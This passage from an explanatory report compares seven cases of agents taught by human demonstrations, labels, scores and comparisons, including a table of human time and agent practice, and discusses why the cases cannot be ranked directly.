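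The most important limitation is that bits don't measure relevance. The 900 comparisons for the backflip contained at most about 1,400 bits, counting ties as a possible answer, which is not much more than the 1,200-bit limit for the one-minute drive. But a minute of someone struggling with the robot's joints would have taught the robot little about backflips, because the recording would mostly show that person's mistakes. The comparisons contained information about the goal, and the agent worked out the movements through practice.

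### The seven cases side by side

Human time in the table includes teaching but not programming. The kart time assumes labeling at game speed. For clothes folding, Xu and colleagues didn't report how long it took to record the 18,695 demonstrations used to train the starting model. Their full set of robot recordings contains 32,518 demonstrations and lasts 531.7 hours, an average of about 59 seconds per demonstration. At that average, the 18,695 demonstrations would last about 306 hours.

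| Case | Who taught | Units of input | Human time | When the person was present | Skill needed | Practice by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | One driver | About 100 images with steering directions | About 4 minutes per type of road | Once, while the network trained | Driving | None |
| Kart | One expert | 15,000 labels until it stopped falling | 50 minutes | Every round | Naming the right steering | 15 laps, the first steered by the expert |
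| Clothes folding | Remote operators | 18,695 demonstrations, then three rounds of takeovers; number of takeovers not reported | About 306 hours of demonstrations (estimate); takeover time not reported | Before training, then in every takeover round | Controlling two robot arms | Three rounds; amount not reported |
| Tetris | Nine people, one agent each | Scores for moves, mostly in the first five games | About 25 minutes each, including practice (planned) | Throughout | Recognizing a good move | Three games to reach 66 lines per game |
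| Backflip | Researchers | 900 comparisons | Under an hour | At intervals throughout | Recognizing a better flip | Not reported for the backflip; 50 million steps per Atari game |
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Answers to 12,725 prompts and 33,207 rankings | Not reported | Before reinforcement learning | Writing and judging answers | Answers to 31,144 prompts |
| Software agent | A 30-billion-parameter model | A label for every turn of 2,560 attempts | None for labeling; time spent on the original code and tests not reported | Not during training | Writing code and tests beforehand | 2,560 attempts, shared with the teacher |

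The van used 4 minutes of demonstrations and the kart 50 minutes of labels, but Pomerleau's program supplied the van's examples of recovering from errors, and the two studies measured success differently. The figures therefore don't show that demonstrations are 12 times as efficient as labels. When Ross and colleagues compared both methods on the same kart track, the policy cloned from demonstrations kept falling off the track despite just as much human steering.

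We also can't rank scores against comparisons by comparing 25 minutes of scoring Tetris with an hour of judging backflips. A person can see at once whether a Tetris placement is good, while a backflip depends on a whole series of movements, and 66 cleared lines and a successful landing can't be measured on the same scale. The work of InstructGPT's contractors and the programmers behind the software agent's tests is also hard to compare with these examples, because it covered many kinds of request rather than one skill.

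Even on the same task, success rates may not be comparable if the test conditions differ. Xu and colleagues tested their robot with slightly changed fabrics, colors and starting positions. One model succeeded 85% of the time under these conditions and more than 95% of the time under familiar ones. A difference of ten points between two folding studies could therefore come entirely from the test conditions.

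A direct comparison would give similar groups of people the same task and the same number of minutes, counting time spent watching and waiting. One group would give demonstrations, one would give labels and one would give comparisons, and each group's agent would get the same amount of practice. Repeating the test with more practice would show how far computing can replace human time. None of the seven cases included such a test.
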